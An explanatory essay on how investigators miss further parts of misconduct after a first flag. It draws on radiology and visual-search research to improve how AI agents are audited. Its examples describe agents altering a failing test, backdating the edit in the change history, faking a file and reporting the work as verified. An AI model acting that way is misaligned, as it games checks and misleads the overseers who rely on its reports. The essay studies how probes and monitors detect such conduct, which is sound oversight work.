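# Partial detection: what investigators miss after the first flag, and what this means for investigating AI misbehaviour

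## What is a partial detection, and how can it mislead an investigation?

A partial detection reveals one part of a piece of misconduct while another part stays hidden. The problem has long been familiar in radiology and auditing, where a doctor who has spotted one fracture may overlook a second, and an accountant who has found one false invoice has to decide whether there are more. It now arises with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and sending messages. Nobody watches most of that work step by step, so developers rely on automated tools to flag where something went wrong.

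In an invented case, a company asks an agent to repair a payment program until all its tests pass. One test keeps failing, so the agent changes the test's expected value to match the program's wrong answer. It then rewrites the project's change history so that the edit appears to be months old. In its closing report, the agent claims that the bug is gone and the repair is "fully verified". A second model, which reads only closing reports, flags "fully verified" as doubtful. A reviewer deletes the phrase and closes the matter. The program still pays out wrong amounts, and the test that should catch this still passes.

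The mark on the report is a *flag*, a signal from a person or tool that something at a particular place looks wrong. The act had three *components*, or separable parts: the altered test, the doctored history and the false report. Only the false report was flagged, so this is a partial detection. *Component recall* is the share of the components present that an investigation finds, here one in three. A *full accounting* is a justified statement of all the components, their extent (such as whether the agent altered other tests) and their cause.

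*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) put agents to work in simulated everyday applications and compared their reports with the record of what they had done. One task was to forward a return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent wrote its own text file, gave it the original label's filename, emailed it to the friend and reported that it had sent the printable label. It scored higher on task completion than an agent that admitted the problem. A reviewer who corrected only the false report would leave the friend with a fake label.

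### The tools that raise flags

A *monitor* is a system, often a language model, that reads another model's outputs or actions and scores them for misbehaviour. Some monitors also read the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This written reasoning does not always match the reasoning that produced the answer.

The remaining tools work on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property such as deception. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method in which the model processes the same statements under an instruction to be honest and under an instruction to deceive, and the probe learns to tell the two sets of activations apart.

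A *sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature* is a direction in a model's activations that tends to correspond to one concept. A secondary network learns these directions and breaks each activation into a weighted sum of them; people later label the directions by inspection, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes.

An *activation verbalizer* is a tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary language. The basic version reads one token position at a time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview warns that the descriptions may include invented details.

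Researchers usually grade probes and monitors by *AUROC*, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Catching a case and accounting for it

Suppose an act has m components, and a tool flags each one independently with probability p. The tool misses all of them with probability (1 − p)^m, so the chance of at least one flag is 1 − (1 − p)^m. The chance that it flags every component is p^m.

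With five components and p = 0.5, the tool flags at least one component in 97% of cases and all five in 3%. Of the cases it catches, it flags every component in only one in 31. When an act has more components, the tool is more likely to catch it but less likely to flag all of it.

| Chance of flagging each component | At least one of 3 | All 3 | At least one of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 97% | 3% |
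| 80% | 99.2% | 51% | over 99.9% | 33% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 86% | over 99.9% | 77% |

The bottom row is worrying because a tool that good would almost always flag at least part of a five-part act, but would still miss something in almost a quarter of cases.

The assumption of independence is usually false. If one clue exposes everything (a complete command log, say), an investigator finds either all the components or none, and both chances move towards p. Software flaws give some idea of how far real searches depart from the formula. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, had a language model plant one, three, five or nine security flaws in real source files, then told five models to list every flaw. On C files with five planted flaws, the best model, Llama-3.3-70B, found 54% of the flaws. It found all five in 16% of the files, compared with the roughly 5% that independence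 would predict. The finds were therefore clustered, but the model still missed at least one flaw in about five out of six files.

The chance of finding any given flaw also fell as the number of flaws in a file rose. In C files, Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of flaws when a file held one, 62% when it held three and 46% when it held nine. This is worse than the formula predicts, because the formula holds p fixed. In Python files, though, the same model did slightly better with nine flaws than with one. The drop may also be overstated. If the planting model sometimes inserted fewer flaws than the researchers requested, which seems most likely when they requested nine, some of the flaws counted as missed did not exist.

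Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones do better but haven't closed the gap. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from a company that sells a rival scanner, the most thorough configuration of a language model found 81% of the flaws on the scanner's own list. If a model had an independent 81% chance of finding each of five flaws, it would find all five about 35% of the time. Results also varied between scans. Nearly half of the flaws that only the language models reported turned up in just one of five identical scans.

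Common ways of scoring a detector don't show how much of a run it missed. Zhang and colleagues also trained probes to pick out deceptive runs, and scored each run by its highest-scoring token. Anthropic similarly flagged a training transcript when an SAE feature's maximum activation was in the top 1% relative to a comparison set. A maximum crosses a threshold if any one token does. The score for the run therefore corresponds to the "at least one" column of the table, so a run with one flagged component counts as a success, just like a run with five.

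A high AUROC is therefore compatible with low component recall, and even with catching few deceptive runs. The probe for false claims in Zhang and colleagues' test reached an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 other runs. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of innocent turns, it caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs. At a 2% false-alarm rate it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. The tally of deception types has a similar limitation. It counts each deceptive run only once, as falsification (a false claim), concealment (leaving out a known fact) or equivocation (evasive wording), so it cannot show how often a false claim and a concealment occurred in the same run.

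### Three failures that look alike afterwards

In the payment program example, the inquiry closed with the altered test still in place. The tool may have been unable to detect the edit, the reviewer may have seen it and mistaken it for a legitimate correction, or the reviewer may have stopped before reaching it. The closing memo would be the same in all three cases, but the remedies are very different.

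**The tool could not detect the component.** A monitor that reads only closing reports will never flag an edited test, no matter how often it is run. Probes have less obvious blind spots. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried the standard deception probe on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers. It scored an AUROC of 0.984 when the model was explicitly told to lie in a game, but 0.374, worse than guessing, on one set where the model lied under pressure about facts it knew. A probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697 on that set. Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each set after seeing the results, so this gain is an upper bound. The forum post *Cross-dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* reports a similar drop. Probes with a mean AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from their own dataset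 averaged 0.468 on other datasets.

What a tool detects also depends on where and how it reads. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) fed a verbalizer the average of the activations over a window of tokens, to cover long transcripts with less compute. Some of their test models were keeping a secret word, and its trace showed mostly at the start of the reply, so the verbalizer recovered the word less often as the window widened. When a model had fabricated a record, the trace ran through the whole fabricated passage, and widening the window helped until it was longer than the passage. A single window width would therefore suit one of these components and dilute the trace of the other.

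An investigator can address a blind spot by using a different tool or pointing the same tool elsewhere, but this does not always work. Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why a verbalizer's output might omit useful information: the activations do not contain it, training does not reward describing it, or the verbalizer has not yet learned to describe it. In the first case, no tool that reads the activations will help, so the investigator has to turn to other evidence, such as the files themselves.

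**The investigator saw the evidence but did not recognise it.** Running more tools over the same evidence adds little in this case. *TrajAudit* (2026) presents an automated system that reads the record of a failed coding run and tries to identify the earliest decisive error. The system located the error only 19–26% of the time when it came in the first fifth of the run, compared with 54–57% for errors in the middle portion. It often chose a later step, where the flawed plan first became visible. The early step was in the record, but nothing around it marked a change from right to wrong. A comparison that makes the missed evidence look odd might help, such as setting an altered test beside an older backup. A second reader who knows what a normal edit looks like might also help.

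A partial detection can happen because **the investigator stopped looking** after the first finding. Radiologists use the term *satisfaction of search* for missing a further abnormality after finding one. The term implies that the search ended early, but whether this explains the misses is disputed. If it does in a given case, the remedy is to change the rule for when an inquiry may close, rather than to use a more sensitive tool.

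To tell these apart, investigators need a record of the search as well as its result. Radiology researchers use eye-trackers to sort misses into abnormalities that the reader never looked at, looked at too briefly to recognise, or looked at for long enough and rejected, as Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) explain in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*. AI investigators could keep a rough equivalent by recording which files the reviewer opened, which token positions the verbalizer read, and why the search ended. Without such a record, they can only guess at the cause of a miss. Pushkar and colleagues describe their models as "giving up" after a few finds, but a model would also produce a short list of flaws if it read the whole file and failed to recognise the rest.

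### What a first flag implies about the rest

Finding one problem should often lead investigators to expect more, even though it feels like being closer to finished. Parts of the same plan tend to occur together. In the payment case, the false report was there to cover up an altered test.

In a made-up example, one run in 100 contains a secretly altered test, and 60% of those runs end in a false report, compared with 2% of all other runs. Out of 10,000 runs, 60 have both the altered test and the false report, and 198 have a false report alone. Once a reviewer has confirmed a false report in a run, the chance that the run also contains an altered test rises from 1% to 60 in 258, or about 23%.

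Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) measured this in scientific publishing. For *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, they inspected 20,621 papers by eye and found wrongly duplicated images in 3.8% of them. They then took 559 of the problem papers and examined 2,425 others by the same first or last authors. The rate there was 11.1%, almost three times as high, and for 38.8% of the 559 they found at least one more problem paper. Knowing whose papers they were reading may have made them slightly more likely to notice duplications. The figures also concern separate papers by people, so applying them to the parts of one act by an AI agent is an inference. For most of the 559, the search found no further problem papers, so a flag is a reason to look for more problems but doesn't establish that there are any.

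A first find should sometimes lower the estimate. If a patient's cough could come from either of two unrelated infections, confirming one makes the other less likely, because the cough no longer needs explaining. Similarly, if an agent's false report turns out to come from a broken test runner that printed "passed" whatever happened, the reviewer has less reason to suspect tampering. Investigators can reasonably treat the first component they find as the whole explanation when the candidates are rival explanations, but doing so is a mistake when the candidates are parts of a plan, because those parts occur together.

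Auditing standards treat a fraud as more likely to be part of a plan than a single act. An older British and Irish standard, the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 240*, held that a fraud is "unlikely to be an isolated occurrence", because it arises from pressure, opportunity or a rationalisation. Those conditions usually last beyond a single false entry in the books. The IAASB's international standard, *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), takes effect for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. It requires an auditor who finds a misstatement due to fraud to work out what it implies for other parts of the audit, and to reconsider how far to trust management's statements and the evidence already collected. For the payment program, that would mean rechecking everything the reviewer had accepted on the agent's word, starting with the passing tests.

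## Does finding one abnormality make people miss the next?

Flora Lysen of Maastricht University has traced how evidence that doctors often misread X-rays prompted investigations into "observer error" in many countries from the late 1940s. In 1962 Tuddenham proposed in the journal *Radiology* that a reader who finds one abnormality feels satisfied that the image makes sense, and stops searching too early. Adamo and colleagues note that researchers didn't test this explanation for about 30 years. Smith's *Error and Variation in Diagnostic Radiology* (1967) is the usual source for the term "satisfaction of search".

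Psychologists who took up the subject around 2010 found that people usually keep searching after their first find. *Self-Induced Attentional Blink* (Adamo, Cain and Mitroff, 2013) therefore uses the term "subsequent search misses", which describes the errors without naming a cause.

Hospital records can't easily show whether finding one abnormality makes radiologists miss the next. Suppose a radiologist reports a broken rib and overlooks a faint shadow on the lung. The rib may have distracted them, or the shadow may have been so faint that they would have missed it anyway. To tell the difference, researchers need to know how often radiologists find the same shadow when the rib is intact.

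The best-known estimate is that these misses make up as much as a third of certain reading errors, and the same doubt applies to it. Adamo and colleagues take it from Anbari and West (1997), who studied missed diagnoses on X-rays of injured necks. It is an upper figure for one part of the body, in patients whose accidents may well have caused several injuries at once. It is also a share of the errors, not the chance of making one. If readers missed 30 injuries in 1,000 patients, up to ten would be misses of this kind, and some of those might have gone unseen whatever else was on the film.

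### Adding a nodule to the same X-ray

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues devised the first laboratory test in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (1990). They took chest X-rays that already showed an abnormality and made a second version of each with a simulated nodule, a small round spot that can be a sign of cancer. The nodule never overlapped the original abnormality, which was identical in both versions. The researchers then scored only what readers reported about the original abnormality.

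The researchers measured accuracy with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Readers rate their confidence that an abnormality is present, and the researchers apply a series of cutoffs to those ratings, from strict to lenient. Each cutoff gives a hit rate (the share of abnormal images that readers flag) and a false-alarm rate (the share of normal images that they flag). The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate across the cutoffs, and the area under it is called the AUROC.

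Adding the nodule significantly reduced the average reader's area under the curve (p = 0.025, so a drop this large would occur by chance about one time in 40 if the nodule made no difference). A second index of accuracy also fell (p = 0.017). The evidence was weaker when the researchers pooled everyone's ratings into a single curve (p = 0.080 for the area and 0.047 for the second index).

A strength of this design is that readers faced the same abnormality both times. But Berbaum and colleagues counted every case, including those in which the reader never noticed the nodule. The experiment therefore shows that readers do worse when a nodule is present, but not whether finding it makes them do worse. Adamo and colleagues call a decline caused by presence alone a "mere presence effect" and want future studies to separate it from the effect of finding the abnormality.

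### Readers who see as well but report less

Twenty-five years later, the Iowa group repeated the test on digital images. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015), 20 radiologists read 64 chest images twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Half of the images contained another abnormality, such as a rib fracture, a collapsed lung or a hernia.

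This time the nodule had no detectable effect on the radiologists' accuracy (p = 0.93) or on how long they spent on each image (p = 0.58). It did make them more reluctant to report the other abnormalities (p < 0.001).

People can report fewer abnormalities and be just as accurate, because an ROC curve separates how well readers can tell abnormal images from normal ones from how sure they need to be before they report one. When the nodule was there, the hit rate at the midpoint between the strictest and most lenient cutoffs fell from about 35% to 29%, and the false-alarm rate fell from 11.5% to 7.5%. The radiologists were moving along the same curve, making fewer correct reports and fewer mistaken ones.

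Radiology researchers now distinguish two forms of the effect. In a *Type I* effect, the hit rate falls but the false-alarm rate stays the same, so readers are worse at telling abnormal from normal. In a *Type II* effect, both rates fall because readers demand more evidence before reporting anything.

Adamo and colleagues describe the early film studies as mainly Type I and the later digital ones as Type II. But the 2015 reanalysis of the early data suggests that readers in those studies had become more reluctant to report abnormalities as well as less accurate. Hits fell from 52% to 45%, and false alarms from 18.5% to 15%. The reluctance seems to have been there from the start, and only the loss of accuracy disappeared in the later studies. Berbaum and colleagues say the reason is unclear, but suggest changes in how radiologists train and work as a possible explanation.

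The reluctance has at least been found more than once. Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*, tested 20 radiologists at or near the end of a working day and again found that an added nodule lowered both hits and false alarms. Tiredness had a different effect, lowering hits more than false alarms.

A fracture goes untreated whether the radiologist failed to see it or half-suspected it but left it out of the report, but preventing these two errors requires solving different problems. In the payment program example, if reviewers behave like the radiologists of 2015, a reviewer who has confirmed the agent's false report might well notice something odd in the change history and decide that it isn't solid enough to mention. Giving the reviewer another hour would then do little good. Requiring reviewers to record weak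 suspicions as well as strong ones might do more. This is an inference from chest X-rays, though, and reviewers of AI agents may not behave like radiologists.

### Letters and luggage

In *Generalized "Satisfaction of Search"*, Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010) studied the question outside the hospital. They ran ten experiments in which untrained people searched for simple shapes, typically a letter T hidden among similar L-like shapes. Some Ts were dark and easy to see, and others were pale. People were more likely to miss a pale T when they had found a dark one in the same display. They also missed second targets when both were pale, so the effect didn't depend on one target being easier to see than the other. The size of the effect varied with conditions such as how common each type of target was.

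These results make it unlikely that the effect is specific to medical training or X-rays. They don't show which form of the effect the students had, because Fleck and colleagues recorded clicks without confidence ratings and calculated the effect from hits alone. A student who overlooked the second T and one who wasn't sure enough to click on it would produce the same data.

Adamo and colleagues report the same pattern in simulated baggage screening. In *Airport Scanner*, a phone game, players tap on forbidden items in X-rayed bags. Across roughly 127,000 bags with two such items, players were on average 14 percentage points less likely to find an item after finding the other one than when that item was the only one in the bag.

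That looks like a serious problem. There is too much data for sampling error to explain it, but measurement error still could.

### The second target is usually the harder one

Because the theories were about what happens after a first find, psychologists began to measure how often people missed a target using only the two-target trials in which they had found the other target first. But people tend to find easy targets before hard ones, so selecting trials in which a target was still undiscovered after the first find also selects trials in which that target was hard to see.

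Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A Novel, Unbiased Approach to Evaluating Subsequent Search Misses*, worked out how large the resulting error can be. Suppose that people find target A 60% of the time whether or not target B is also present. Finding B therefore has no effect on them at all. Now take 1,000 two-target trials in which they find B at some point:

- They find A in 600 of these trials and miss it in 400.
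- In 70% of the 600 trials, or 420, they find A second. In the other 180 they find A first.
- A researcher who wants only "A after B" discards those 180 trials.
- That leaves 820 trials, and people found A in 420 of them, or 51%.

Finding B seems to lower the success rate by nine points from the 60% for A on its own, although the example assumes that it has no effect. The apparent drop arises because the researcher excluded 180 successes and no failures.

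Becker and colleagues turn this into a prediction. Let P(A) and P(B) be the chances of finding each target, and let s be the share of trials with both targets found in which A came second. If finding B makes no difference, the hit rate for A after B should be

P(A) × P(B) × s / [P(A) × P(B) × s + P(B) × (1 − P(A))]

The numerator is the share of trials in which people find B and then A. The denominator adds the trials in which they find B but never A. P(B) cancels, which leaves P(A) × s / [P(A) × s + 1 − P(A)]. In the example this is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.40), or 51%. To show that finding B makes people miss A, a researcher needs a hit rate clearly below 51%, not just below 60%.

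The table gives the predicted hit rate for A after B when finding B has no effect:

| True hit rate for A | A found second in 90% of trials with both found | In 70% | In 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 86% | 82% |
| 60% | 57% | 51% | 43% |
| 30% | 28% | 23% | 18% |

The false effect is small when people nearly always find B first. It is largest, at 17 points in the middle row, when either target may be found first and A is moderately hard to find.

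The *Airport Scanner* figure came from this kind of comparison. If players catch a typical item 80% of the time, and either item in a bag is equally likely to come first, the formula gives an apparent drop of 13 points even when finding one item has no effect on finding the other. The 80% is an illustrative guess, and real bags will vary. But the average of 14 points can't by itself show that finding one forbidden item made anyone miss another.

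Radiology is less exposed to this problem because many of its studies never discarded detections based on the order in which readers made them. The 1990 experiment kept every case. Becker and colleagues are more suspicious of a 1994 study of missed fractures by Berbaum and others. Its effect was not significant across all cases, and became significant only when the researchers limited the analysis to the 85% in which readers had reported the other abnormality. Becker and colleagues argue that the discarded 15% probably contained many detections.

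This criticism seems too harsh, even on the critics' own assumptions. If the two finds are independent, readers detect the fracture just as often in the discarded cases as in the remaining ones, so dropping those cases shouldn't lower the hit rate. The bias appears when researchers select cases by which abnormality came first. A simpler reason to be cautious about the 1994 result is that one analysis showed the effect and the broader one didn't.

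### How much of the effect survives

Becker and colleagues applied their formula to two experiments of their own, in which 59 students searched grids of 24 letters for a T and an O. The usual calculation gave a significant effect in both experiments, but no effect remained when they compared the results with the formula's prediction. They also made a cruder comparison that discarded no trials, and the students found each letter about as often when the other was present as when it was absent. Statistical tests comparing the two possibilities favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by between about 4 to 1 and 7 to 1.

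A later reanalysis by Becker and colleagues suggests that the laboratory effect is not just a mistake in arithmetic. They used data from an experiment that Adamo, Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff published in 2019, in which 30 students searched for dark and pale Ts. Researchers have calculated the effect on the pale T in four ways from these data. The results are in Cohen's d, which here is the average drop in hit rate divided by how much that drop varies from person to person.

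| Two-target trials counted | Compared with | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Dark T found, in either order | All trials with a pale T alone | 0.93 |
| Dark T found first | All trials with a pale T alone | 1.63 |
| Dark T found first | Trials with a pale T alone in the same layout | 1.50 |
| Dark T found first | The formula's prediction | 0.95 |

The top row is the calculation that Fleck and colleagues used in 2010. Its result nearly matches the bottom row, probably because the 2010 method drops trials in which people missed the dark T but doesn't drop any because of the order of the finds. In the worked example above, it would count all 600 successes in 1,000 trials and correctly return 60%. Psychologists adopted the stricter method in the second row to isolate the effect of a first find, and it made the estimate about 75% larger.

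In the study in the third row, Adamo, Cox and their co-workers tried to remove the bias. For every display with two Ts, they made two copies, each with a different T replaced by a distractor. This let them compare a pale T that people found second, or missed, with the same T in the same position when it was the only T in the display. This is close to the radiologists' design, and it should work if the layout of a display determines how hard a target is to find.

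Becker and colleagues tested whether layout determines which T is easier to find. In about 29% of layouts, people found the pale T before the dark one. If layout alone determined this, people would also have found the pale T faster in those same layouts when each T appeared alone, so 29% of all layouts would show both results. If layout made no difference, about 8% would. The actual figure was 12%. Most of what makes a target hard to find on a given trial seems to be something other than layout, perhaps where people happen to look first or how alert they are at that moment. Matching the layouts therefore removed only a little of the bias.

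Even so, an effect of 0.95 is large by the usual standards of psychology. Becker and colleagues also predicted the order of finds using only how long people took when each T appeared alone, and the effect was still 0.79.

A simpler check supports the same conclusion. The students found the pale T 64% of the time when it was alone and the dark T 85% of the time. If the two finds were independent, the students should have found both in about 54% of two-target displays, but they found both in 45%. The shortfall may be greater than nine points, because people who are good at finding one kind of T are probably good at finding the other, which would raise the expected figure above 54%. This check doesn't select by order, so the bias can't explain the shortfall. But it doesn't show whether the shortfall came from finding the first T or from its mere presence.

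Nobody has established why the effect remained in one laboratory and disappeared in the other. The targets in the 2019 experiment differed sharply in brightness, so perhaps people are more likely to miss the next target when the first is very noticeable. Becker and colleagues couldn't check most published effects, because the papers rarely report how often people found the targets in each order, so they don't claim that most of those effects are false.

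Their formula has its own weakness because it assumes that finding A and finding B would be independent if there were no effect. Someone whose attention wanders during a trial is likely to miss both targets. The trials in which they find B are then their more attentive ones, so they should find A more often than usual in those trials. A prediction that ignores this will be too low and will hide part of any real effect.

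The size of the measured effect also depends on which trials P(A) and P(B) come from. Becker and colleagues take them from trials with a single target, while Adamo and colleagues, restating the formula in their review, take them from the two-target trials. If finding B makes people miss A, the hit rate for A is already lower in two-target trials, so a prediction based on it is also lower and the effect looks smaller than it is.

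*Great Expectations*, an experiment on how initial instructions change visual search, shows how much the baseline can affect the result. Its two groups found both targets in 56% and 53% of two-target trials, which was not a significant difference, but they differed significantly on the standard measure of subsequent search misses. That measure subtracts second-target accuracy from single-target accuracy, so people can score worse simply by being better at finding a lone target.

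Researchers who test human or AI reviewers on planted misconduct could easily repeat these mistakes. Suppose they plant an altered test and a false report in the same run, then look only at reviewers who found the report first. Those reviewers will seem to miss the altered test unusually often, even if the report didn't distract them. It would be safer to plant each component alone in some runs and both together in others, and to count every find regardless of order. Pushkar and colleagues counted planted security flaws in roughly this way, so selecting by order can't explain why detection fell in C files as the number of flaws rose.

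## Why is the next target missed, and what has reduced the misses?

If Tuddenham was right that readers feel satisfied and stop too soon, they should spend less time on an image with two abnormalities than on an image with one, because they will usually find one of the two sooner than they would find a lone one. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991) timed radiologists reading chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. According to Adamo and colleagues, the radiologists spent about as long on both.

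Equal total times don't quite rule out early stopping, because a radiologist who spends five seconds examining the nodule has five seconds less for everything else. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues checked this in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (1998) by tracking the eyes of 20 radiologists. With a nodule present, the radiologists spent 9.4 seconds looking at the area around abnormalities they went on to miss, about the same as the 9.5 seconds they spent looking at the abnormalities they found when there was no nodule. The study had only nine abnormal images, but too little time spent looking can't explain those misses.

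Samuel and colleagues (1995), in *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search*, recorded shorter searches on images with more than one abnormality. But they limited each search to 30 seconds, and Adamo and colleagues point out that the radiologists ran out of time on more than 80% of trials. The search times are therefore weak evidence of when the radiologists would have chosen to stop.

### Stopping too soon

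Experiments on differences between people give better support to early stopping as an explanation. In one that Adamo and colleagues describe, the people who stopped searching soonest after finding a first target missed the most second targets, even after the researchers controlled for scores on a separate test of sustained attention. People who stop early may also differ in other ways, such as how much they care about the task, so this doesn't prove that searching longer would have helped them.

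Searchers' expectations seem to affect whether they miss the next target. In *“Satisfaction” in search*, Stothart and Brockmole (2019) sometimes asked people who had found one target whether they expected another. Those who did searched longer and missed fewer targets.

In *Expectations Influence Visual Search*, Hartzell (2017) taught 36 students that a circle or a square shown before each display predicted the number of targets and their colours. When a second target was unlikely, the students searched for less time, missed more second targets and looked less often at items in unexpected colours. Because Hartzell controlled the expectations, this is stronger evidence that expectations cause misses. Stopping sooner was still a sensible use of the students' time, since they had learned that a second target was improbable in those displays.

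A small piece of evidence comes from reading text, which is closer to what a reviewer of AI logs does. In Gloskey's undergraduate thesis, *Visual Search Array Structure and Satisfaction of Search Errors* (2018), people who had spotted an obvious typo searched less thoroughly afterwards and were more likely to miss a subtle one.

People sometimes stop searching too soon, but rarely right after the first find, and many of their misses happen while they are still searching.

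### Looking for more of the same

Berbaum's group also suggested that finding one target biases people towards similar ones, a theory known as *perceptual set*. Under this theory, a radiologist who has just found a fracture would be primed for more fractures and more likely to overlook a tumour.

Similarity between two targets partly explains why people miss the second after finding the first. The best evidence comes from simulated baggage screening with nearly 100 kinds of forbidden item. Adamo and colleagues report that people missed fewer second items when the two were the same colour or belonged to the same category, such as a gun and bullets, and fewest when they were identical, such as two pistols. But the effect remained even when the items were identical, and Fleck and colleagues' students also missed second Ts that were as pale as the first.

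The results in a poster by Clark, Cain and colleagues (2010), *Reducing satisfaction of search errors in visual search*, are hard for the theory to explain. They used varied targets, so a bias towards the first one found should have made people miss the second. But people found targets just as accurately in displays with two as in displays with one. The targets were also easy to tell from the distractors, so the experiment changed two things at once. It shows that variety alone isn't enough to cause the misses.

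### Using up attention and memory

According to the *resource depletion* theory, a found target takes up attention and working memory (the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once), leaving less for the rest of the search.

Some of the evidence concerns the attentional blink, a brief lapse in which people miss a second target that appears a fraction of a second after the first. Psychologists usually produce it by flashing items one at a time on a screen. In *Self-Induced Attentional Blink*, 28 people instead searched a still display at their own pace while an eye-tracker recorded when they looked at each item. They recognised a pale T less accurately when they looked at it 135 to 405 milliseconds after a dark one than when they looked at it about a second after (p = 0.003).

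That lapse covers roughly one item, because the searchers took about 270 milliseconds to look at an item and move to the next. It can explain why someone misses a second T that is almost the next thing they look at, but not one they reach five seconds later.

Adamo and colleagues report that distractors crowded around a target made people miss it when it was the second target, but not when it was the only one. This is what we would expect if people had less attention to spare after finding the first target.

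In *Memory for found targets interferes with subsequent performance in multiple-target visual search*, Cain and Mitroff (2013) tried to separate the effect of remembering the first target from the distraction of still seeing it. They changed the first target as soon as people found it. Removing it improved accuracy on the second target, and so did giving it a distinctive colour. Replacing it with an ordinary distractor didn't help, even though the target was no longer visible. They concluded that remembering the first target interferes with the search more than still seeing it does.

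A simpler explanation fits all three results without assuming any limit on memory. Searchers know they can ignore the found T's spot if the T vanishes or turns a bright colour, but they may waste time checking it again if the T becomes another L-like shape.

The resource depletion theory is also incomplete. Adamo and colleagues object that it doesn't explain why people would keep devoting attention to a target after finding it, and it doesn't predict that similar targets will be easier to find.

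### A theory that tries to unite the others

Adamo and colleagues proposed the *attentional template theory* in 2021 to fill those gaps. An attentional template is a mental picture of what one is looking for. People can keep the general goal of a search in long-term memory with little effort. In the theory, finding a target puts a picture of that target into working memory as the new template. The picture would take up working memory and draw attention towards similar targets, and these effects would wear off as it fades. People who stop searching early would miss more because the picture has not yet faded.

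Few tests have been done so far. *The Attentional Template Theory of Multiple-target Search Errors* (Adamo and Schmidt, 2024) reports three behavioural experiments and one that recorded brain activity. People missed the second target more often when it differed from the first in shape and rotation. The P300, a brain response linked to recognising targets, was also smaller when the two targets differed. The increase in misses appeared only in searches of about a second or less.

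Results from simulated mammograms were mixed. In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* (2023), novices were more likely to miss a second lesion if it looked unlike the first, but experienced searchers found similar and dissimilar lesions equally often. Both groups took longer to reach the dissimilar ones.

The theory explains laboratory results well, but the effect it describes lasts about a second, which seems too brief to explain much of what goes wrong in a long investigation. If someone reads an agent's command log for an hour and misses an altered test, the cause probably isn't a still-fading picture of the previous find.

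### Where the eyes went

Eye-tracking helps show which of these problems caused a given miss. Researchers such as Wolfe (2024) call the three kinds of miss *search errors* (the searcher never looked at the target), *recognition errors* (looked at it too briefly) and *decision errors* (looked at it and rejected it). They often use a cutoff of about one second of looking to separate recognition errors from decision errors.

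Most missed abnormalities on X-rays are not search errors, so early stopping is not the main cause. In Samuel and colleagues' experiment, eight radiologists were worse at detecting nodules when the chest image also contained another abnormality (p < 0.005). According to Adamo and colleagues, the radiologists had looked at about 90% of the nodules they missed.

That 90% includes nodules they would have missed anyway, so it doesn't show what effect the other abnormality had. But recognition errors were 20% more common when there was more than one abnormality, and the radiologists looked for a long time at missed nodules only when the image contained nothing else abnormal. They still looked at the nodule when there was another abnormality, but its presence seems to have shortened the look. Kundel, Nodine and Toto (1999), in *Eye-position study of the effects of a verbal prompt and pictorial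 backgrounds*, similarly concluded that prominent abnormalities leave a radiologist's search strategy unchanged but interfere with recognising a nodule.

People searching for Ts among Ls look at only about half of the second targets they miss, according to Adamo and colleagues, which is a smaller share than for radiologists. Radiologists know where abnormalities tend to occur, whereas a T can be anywhere in the display. A T is also easy to recognise once someone looks straight at it, while a nodule can blend into normal anatomy. Early stopping could therefore account for more of the misses in the laboratory than in the clinic. It may not account for all the unseen Ts, because people whose working memory is full also take in less from the edges of their vision.

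The distinction between recognition and decision errors is much less reliable. In the 1998 eye-tracking experiment, radiologists looked at the region around missed abnormalities for more than seven seconds on average. The one-second rule classes these misses as decision errors, meaning that the radiologists saw the abnormalities and rejected them. *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 2000) asked radiologists to describe what they were looking at, and most of the misses linked to the nodule seemed to be recognition errors instead.

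The spoken reports are probably the better guide to what radiologists noticed, because someone can look at a region for seven seconds and spend most of that time on its normal tissue. But both experiments predate the studies in which a nodule made radiologists more reluctant to report abnormalities without making them less accurate. That reluctance looks more like a problem with deciding what to report, so the results from 2000 may not describe how radiologists miss things now.

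### Checklists and reading aloud

Tuddenham's remedy was to have radiologists scan each film in a fixed order, such as left to right, and to train them with an automatic scanning device. If radiologists stop searching too soon, making them cover the whole image should help. A checklist does something similar, and it should also counter a bias towards abnormalities like the first, because it prompts them to consider several parts of the body. Checklists should therefore work under either theory.

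In *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006) gave 20 radiologists a written checklist and had them read 57 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. About half of the X-rays contained another abnormality. Adding the nodule had no detectable effect on how accurately the radiologists found the other abnormality.

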